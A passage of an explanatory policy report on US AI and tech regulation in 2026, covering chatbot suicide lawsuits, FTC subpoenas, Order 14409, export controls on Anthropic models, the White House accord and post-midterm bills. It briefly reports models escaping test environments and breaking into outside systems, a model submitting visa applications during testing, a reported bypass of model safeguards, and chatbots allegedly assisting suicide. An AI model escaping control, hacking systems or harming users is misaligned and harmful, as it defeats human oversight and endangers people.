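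The order also binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The states tried to address this with a provision that if other platforms accept similar terms, the limits will tighten to one hour a day and no use from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. That gives Meta's competitors little reason to agree, though Meta now has an interest in urging them to. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told The Journal that only Congress could make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

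A scandal can evidently lead to binding rules, but slowly. Nearly five years after Haugen released her documents, a court had imposed on Meta some duties similar to those in the children's safety bill that Congress never passed.

### Chatbots and suicide

Families have brought similar claims against AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She said he had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character Technologies' technology, agreed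 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, brought the best-known case against OpenAI. Their complaint, filed that August, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Seven more suits followed in November 2025.

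Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than it protects Instagram, because a chatbot composes its own answers rather than showing what other users wrote. Causation is the harder question for the plaintiffs, because most of the people in these cases were already in distress and a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14. Their central claim, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to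 work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

A deception claim has an advantage over the families' suits because a state has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits are at an early stage, though, and the states' case against Meta took almost three years to reach trial.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

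In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had started the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

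The FTC is relying on its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it demand documents and testimony before accusing anyone. A company can object, and if it refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Many investigations end without charges. Khan's FTC opened one into OpenAI in 2023, and it produced no public case in the next two years. If the agency finds a violation this time, it will probably seek a consent order, perhaps with outside safety tests, or sue for an injunction. It would have trouble getting money, since first violations usually bring no fine and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling ended the agency's main way of recovering consumers' losses in federal court.

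Even an order may not settle a dispute. In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the 2019 Facebook order to stop the company from profiting from minors' data. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer was still arguing in November 2026 that a federal court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement.

Elections matter more in this investigation than in the antitrust cases because no judge is involved yet and the FTC decides whether to continue. Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the investigation could become a way to punish companies he dislikes. A grudge against Anthropic, which has quarreled with the administration, can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and its president is a major Trump donor. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs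 and changes to how it designs its models.

### Courts as a route for public anger

A lawsuit avoids the obstacles that stop bills in Congress, and voters still have some influence over it. They elect most state attorneys general, who have good reason to sue an unpopular company, and they serve on juries. The suits over children came closest to addressing what people were angry about. The antitrust cases were less connected to that anger, since few Facebook users who resented the Cambridge Analytica scandal were asking for new rules on default search engines.

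Slowness is the greatest weakness of enforcing existing law, and a market can change enough during a case to affect the outcome. TikTok's growth helped Meta defeat the FTC, and the arrival of chatbots helped Google keep Chrome. AI markets change even faster, so a monopoly case filed against an AI company today might describe a market that no longer exists when a judge rules.

Courts also generally act after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable for autoplay, where a judge can compensate one teenager and protect others, but it would be no use against the catastrophes that California's and New York's frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, because the damages could exceed what any company can pay.

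The threat of a verdict can still lead a company to change its product before a case is decided. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots while it was still fighting the lawsuits. No court had ordered either change. Both companies were also facing new legislation in California, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

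## The White House and the most capable AI models, April–December 2026

A federal agency can sometimes use existing law to restrict a product overnight, while lawsuits take years. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against two AI models three days after their release. Until then the Trump administration had mostly been repealing federal AI rules and trying to block state ones. It began to change its approach after a company warned about its own model.

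### Anthropic's warning and a canceled order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

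The government could already test unreleased models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not make the tests public or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

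The White House drafted an executive order to create a separate review in which the government could examine a model for up to 90 days before other outside organizations received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. They argued that a longer review would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports.

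Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he did so after David Sacks got involved. Sacks had left his White House post but still advised the president. Trump was not keen on the draft either.

The version Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The two notable changes BGR found were a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30, and the addition of the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. A source told Axios that some people in the negotiations had wanted a mandatory review, but that Sacks secured a voluntary one.

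### What Order 14409 asks of developers

The order tells agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses and to build a review process for powerful models within 60 days. As Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, the review works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified threshold for the model's cyber capabilities.
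2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, and it sets no condition for releasing the model to the public. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

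Biden's Order 14110 had required developers to report their test results but not to hand over their models. Under Trump's order, the government asks developers for the models themselves, but participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause applies only to that section, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

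### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

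On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export something. The letter covered Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and it applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners on such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the letter did not require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) recounts that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

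The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

It is doubtful that either power covers the use of a chatbot. Export law applies to some transfers inside the country. If a company in Ohio gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Commerce applied the same idea to a Canadian who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.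 A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company could extract much of a model's ability without seeing its code, through distillation, which involves asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The controls had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handled the model's weights directly.

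The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to justify under a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner.

Opposition came quickly. In the June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office questioned what the new use of these powers meant for other AI developers. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were also worried. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

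Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it exempted a list of trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* pointed out that this did little to settle whether export controls were the right tool. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a license, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit, so the courts may never decide whether the controls were legal.

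Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, limited the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

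In the last days of June, the government therefore had a say in who could use the newest models from two leading developers. The Commerce Department had written the list of permitted users for Mythos 5, and OpenAI had shared its own list for GPT-5.6 with the government. OpenAI's limit on access lasted into July, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

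In early August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that Order 14409 called for, but it had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Classifying the threshold is easy to justify, since a public list of dangerous hacking abilities could help attackers. It is harder to see why the rest had to be secret, such as how long a review takes or how a developer can dispute the result.

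### Is this de facto licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In its account, no single step created a licensing system, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best products would be reluctant to refuse a request. The paper says the secrecy adds to the risk of abuse. An administration could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's.

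The administration says the review is voluntary, and its order disclaims any licensing requirement. Events give this position some support. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI got approval for its broad launch 12 days after the preview.

The table applies the four-part test for binding oversight to each step.

| Step | Duty on a company | Legal source | Penalty for refusing | Durability |
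|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, June | None | The president's authority over agencies | None | The next president can revoke it |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic needed a license for foreign users | Export Control Reform Act, on a doubtful reading | Fines or prosecution | Ended by letter after 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June–July | None | A government request | None in law | Ended with the government's approval |
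| Review framework, August | None, according to the administration | Order 14409 | Unknown | The administration can change it without telling the public |
| White House accord, September, and its deadlines, December | None | The companies' own promises | None in the accord | A company can withdraw |

Only the export controls were binding, and they did not require Anthropic to make its models safer. They restricted who could use them.

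"De facto licensing" is nonetheless a fair description of the period from June 12 to July 8, when one developer needed a license for most of the world and another waited for approval. Whether the term fits the months since is less certain, because outsiders cannot see how the framework operates or whether any developer has refused a request. If the framework is licensing, it lacks the protections of an ordinary license, whose applicants can read the criteria, ask for reasons and appeal. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead create an approval requirement by statute.

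The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. That seems better than relying on a 30-day review that a developer can decline or an export rule that may not apply.

### The independence of the testers

CAISI is poorly placed to check either the companies or the White House. No statute establishes it yet, so this administration has been able to rename it twice, most recently as CAISSI in the fall of 2026. It reports through the National Institute of Standards and Technology to the commerce secretary, who signed the letter against Anthropic and whose department promotes American exports. It also needs companies' consent to access their models, so it has a reason not to antagonize them.

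Under Order 14409, the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the institute that houses CAISI has only a consulting role. The order therefore did not make CAISI more independent. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian office and can handle classified tests. But its results are less likely to become public, so voters would have to trust the administration's account of them.

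The problem matters more because officials treated developers differently. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk in February. The later request to OpenAI suggests that a grudge was not the only motive, but it was only a request, whereas Anthropic received a legal order. An independent tester with published criteria could have shown whether the models differed enough to justify the different treatment.

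### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and that some had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later official statements list under its parent company, SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

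Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Controls during training and deployment that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including checks that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
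- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is broader than Order 14409 because its controls also cover biological and chemical risks. It mentions that the government might eventually write the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

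Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to work out what the federal government should do about AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair. The vice president, the defense secretary and Sacks are also members, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

The task force's first action came before its first official meeting. After a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" but announced no penalty. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the official meeting on October 15, according to Stan (2026),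 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

At that meeting, the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027.

### The December deadlines and what a default would cost

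The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

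These dates make it easier to check whether a company has taken the first steps it promised, such as having an auditor by January 1. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

The audits under Illinois's AI law start a year later, but developers must publish a summary of the results, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's own board. Signatories that the Illinois law will cover would have needed an auditor anyway, so the accord mostly means they hire one sooner.

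If one of the six companies has no auditor on January 1, the government cannot fine it for that, and the accord gives nobody a right to sue. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argued that the FTC could treat a broken 2023 pledge as deception. As with the invented firm Marlow, the case would be much stronger if the company had also made the promise to its customers. If the company sells shares, investors can also sue over false statements about its safety practices.

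The FTC's role is awkward because Ferguson helps run the task force that supervises the accord while his agency investigates Anthropic and OpenAI. That could make the companies take the deadlines more seriously. But a company might also keep a promise because it fears an unrelated case, or escape one because it is on good terms with the White House.

### Security, China, industry and the election

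Security fears best explain when the administration acted. The draft order followed Mythos, the export controls followed the reported bypass, and the accord followed the hacking incidents, which its text addresses. The October warning followed the visa applications.

Rivalry with China was an argument both for and against controls on AI. It was part of the legal case for keeping Fable and Mythos from foreigners, but Trump also said he canceled the May order because he feared the United States would lose ground to competitors abroad.

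Industry access mainly explains why the terms were so mild. Companies objected to a 90-day review and got 30 days, and Sacks kept it voluntary. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with Trump, though this does not prove that their donations bought these terms. In one case, access had the opposite effect, when a company's warning to officials led to the harshest measure of the year.

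This is a difficult case for the theory of quiet politics, which predicts that business wins when voters are not paying attention. Developers did well in the private negotiations over Order 14409, but Anthropic then lost its two best products for 18 days because of a private letter that voters had not asked for. The theory leaves out security officials, who can have their own reasons to confront a company and do not need public support to do it.

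The election probably influenced the accord more than the earlier steps. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterms. The same Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), described growing pressure on the administration over AI and called the data center backlash a political challenge for Republicans. When reporters asked whether his support for data centers could cost Republicans votes, Trump promised the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the event about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

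That is the best evidence connecting any of these steps to public anger, but it is circumstantial, and the hacking incidents alone might have produced a similar pledge. For the steps between April and August, there is hardly any such evidence. Order 14409 is about cyberattacks and national security, and an administration trying to calm voters would have had little reason to keep its safety framework secret. The accord, by contrast, came with half an hour of questions on the White House driveway, with the chief executives lined up behind the president. It put no legal duty on any of them.

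## Congress and the midterm elections, July–December 2026

Members of Congress wrote several bills that would have turned promises like those in the September accord into law, but none got a floor vote before the midterms. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and within a month members had put forward stricter proposals, which have not become law either.

### The bills that stalled before the election

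In June, members of both parties opposed a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the 269-page text within hours.

On July 23 the two tried again with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as the state laws, so the bill resembled a national version of Illinois's law.

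The sponsors also wanted uniform standards instead of differing state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out that state rules on catastrophic risk would have lapsed immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would have taken years to set up. ARI also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The June draft would have blocked state rules for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill's block had no end date.

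Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The House took up a bill that week about data centers and electricity costs, but it would require state regulators only to consider charging data centers the full cost of new power.

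September brought much more pressure. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The heads of both companies called for slower development. Members of Congress responded with new bills and promoted old ones:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal testing program. Developers of advanced AI would have had to take part before deploying a model, or pay at least $1 million a day.
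- Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a similar "kill switch" bill in the House. A release from the Office of Rep. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea, although the pollster, the AI Policy Institute, favors regulation.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
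- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have told the Commerce Department's testing center to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. It answered a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help in pacing that work, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

All of these bills stalled because the majority's leaders did not give them floor time. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted past Election Day. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The day after Johnson's interview, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Few Republican leaders would have wanted to spend the last days before an election on a bill the president had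 just ridiculed.

Senators were no more hopeful about passing AI legislation. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both remarks from an Associated Press survey of Congress. No bill got far enough to need 60 votes, so the filibuster can't explain this failure.

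Warner's remark resembles the theory that focusing events produce laws. The hacking incidents were arguably such an event, but the alarm peaked when Congress was about to leave Washington. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone.

### A company writes its own bill

Negotiations continued in private. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. A month later, a reported bill by Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still seemed far from agreement, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

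Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft would have let the government block the launch of a model that posed a catastrophic risk through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act left that decision to developers, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered Anthropic's draft much weaker overall and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. After other safety advocates also criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

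According to the theory of quiet politics, companies help write the laws that govern them when few people are watching. Here the leak drew in critics who understood the details, and the company made concessions within four days, with little involvement from ordinary voters.

### Super PACs for and against AI regulation

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, opposes most state regulation of AI. When it launched in August 2025, it announced about $100 million in backing from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own committees, mostly on state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor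 AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, one from each party.

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly and was running in the Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in Manhattan. By early 2026 Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate had spent more than $1 million against him. Its ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company because of its immigration work.

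A group formed to oppose AI regulation was therefore running ads about immigration, which suggests it doubted that Democrats would reject a candidate for regulating AI. It probably also aimed the campaign at other state legislators, who could see long before the June primary how sponsoring a safety bill might hurt them politically. But the ads also made Bores better known, and he used the attacks to raise money. An affiliate of Public First spent about $450,000 supporting him.

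Win rates are a poor way to judge these groups, because a super PAC that backs candidates in safe seats will win most of its races without affecting the results. Leading the Future's affiliates supported candidates from both parties. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), the only competitive race they entered in November was South Carolina's Senate race, which they lost. Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that groups favoring AI safety "won big", but some of their candidates would have won anyway in a year of Democratic victories.

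Newton (2026) reported in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections and got almost nothing for it. This result is better evidence about the year's politics than about AI, since Musk had many other reasons to want Republicans to win.

Some Democrats also tried to use preemption against Republicans. Tomorrow Together planned a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, for voting to block state AI laws. All four had voted for the 2025 budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes polls that the group commissioned in those districts. In the polls, voters were more concerned about the attempt to block state laws than about data centers, and they trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives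 accountable, by seven to ten points.

A group about to run such ads has an interest in publishing polls like these, and the campaign began only five days before the election, when many people had already voted. Still, at least one House Republican voted for a bill in 2025 without knowing it contained the moratorium, and by late 2026 a vote like that could appear in a television ad.

### The result, and the races fought over data centers

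The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. Greene's article on the filibuster also gives 56 for the Senate. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Democratic Senate gains, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. The Kansas win was the party's first there since 1932.

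Several winners had campaigned against data centers or the AI industry. Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers" because Husted had recruited them to the state with tax breaks. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, adds three more:

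- Annie Andrews won South Carolina's Senate seat after backing a data center moratorium.
- Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan after proposing a public "AI dividend" and a federal agency for frontier models.
- Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, took a House seat from the Republicans.

Democrats won nearly everywhere, which makes these races weak evidence that AI decided elections. In Texas they also won the Senate race and many other state offices, so Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centers. Voters were angry about prices, tariffs, corruption and the war with Iran. Abbott had also grown more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached, as had Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, who was reelected.

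### How 1% and 56% can both be right

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

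A hypothetical nurse in Ohio blames a new data center for a sharp rise in her electricity bill. When asked what drove her vote, she says the cost of living. When asked only about AI and data centers, she says they were a major factor. When shown a list of industries, she says she wants a crackdown on AI companies and on her health insurer. All three answers are honest, but only the second and third mention AI.

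Question format made a similar difference before the election, when less than 4% named AI in a Pew question that asked for a single issue, but 35% did in an AP-NORC question that allowed several. The NBC question probably exaggerates AI's influence, because people can agree that a serious-sounding issue matters without ranking it against others. The Cygnal question probably understates it, because it leaves out voters' second and third reasons.

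The answers to the question about a crackdown, like those to Quinnipiac's question about stricter guardrails, show which position people take but little about how much they care. In the CBS exit poll, opponents of data centers leaned toward Democratic candidates, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so the result doesn't show that the issue led anyone to switch parties.

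### Can an election give a mandate on AI?

Because a vote for a candidate covers all of that candidate's positions, a party claiming a mandate for an AI law would have to show that its candidates proposed the law, that voters knew about it, and that it changed enough votes to matter. The midterms come closest to meeting those conditions for limits on data centers in a few states. They fall far short for audits or licensing of frontier models, which few campaigns discussed in any detail.

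Many people claimed a mandate anyway. Haven wrote in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that the vote showed "clearly how voters feel about AI". Newton saw a strong mandate against data centers, billionaires' influence on elections and the threat to jobs, but no agreement on what to do about them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, doubted that even the opposition to data centers amounted to a national mandate, because some places want the development.

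A mandate can affect Congress even if it is partly imaginary. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), the political scientists Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which politicians and the press widely agreed that voters had sent a message. They found that many members of Congress then departed from their usual voting patterns, but only for months. Hashim similarly thinks the 2026 election may determine what happens to AI, even though he believes AI was decisive only in certain local races and ballot measures. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also separates AI's role in the vote from the result's effect on AI policy.

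### Three bills after the election

By December 4, members had put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government stop dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

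| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Form | Revision of the July bill | Senate bill announced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators with access inside the largest developers | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
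| Standard for a model | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | Order corrections or a pause if a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk | Refuse approval | Block a release, or issue an emergency order to halt |

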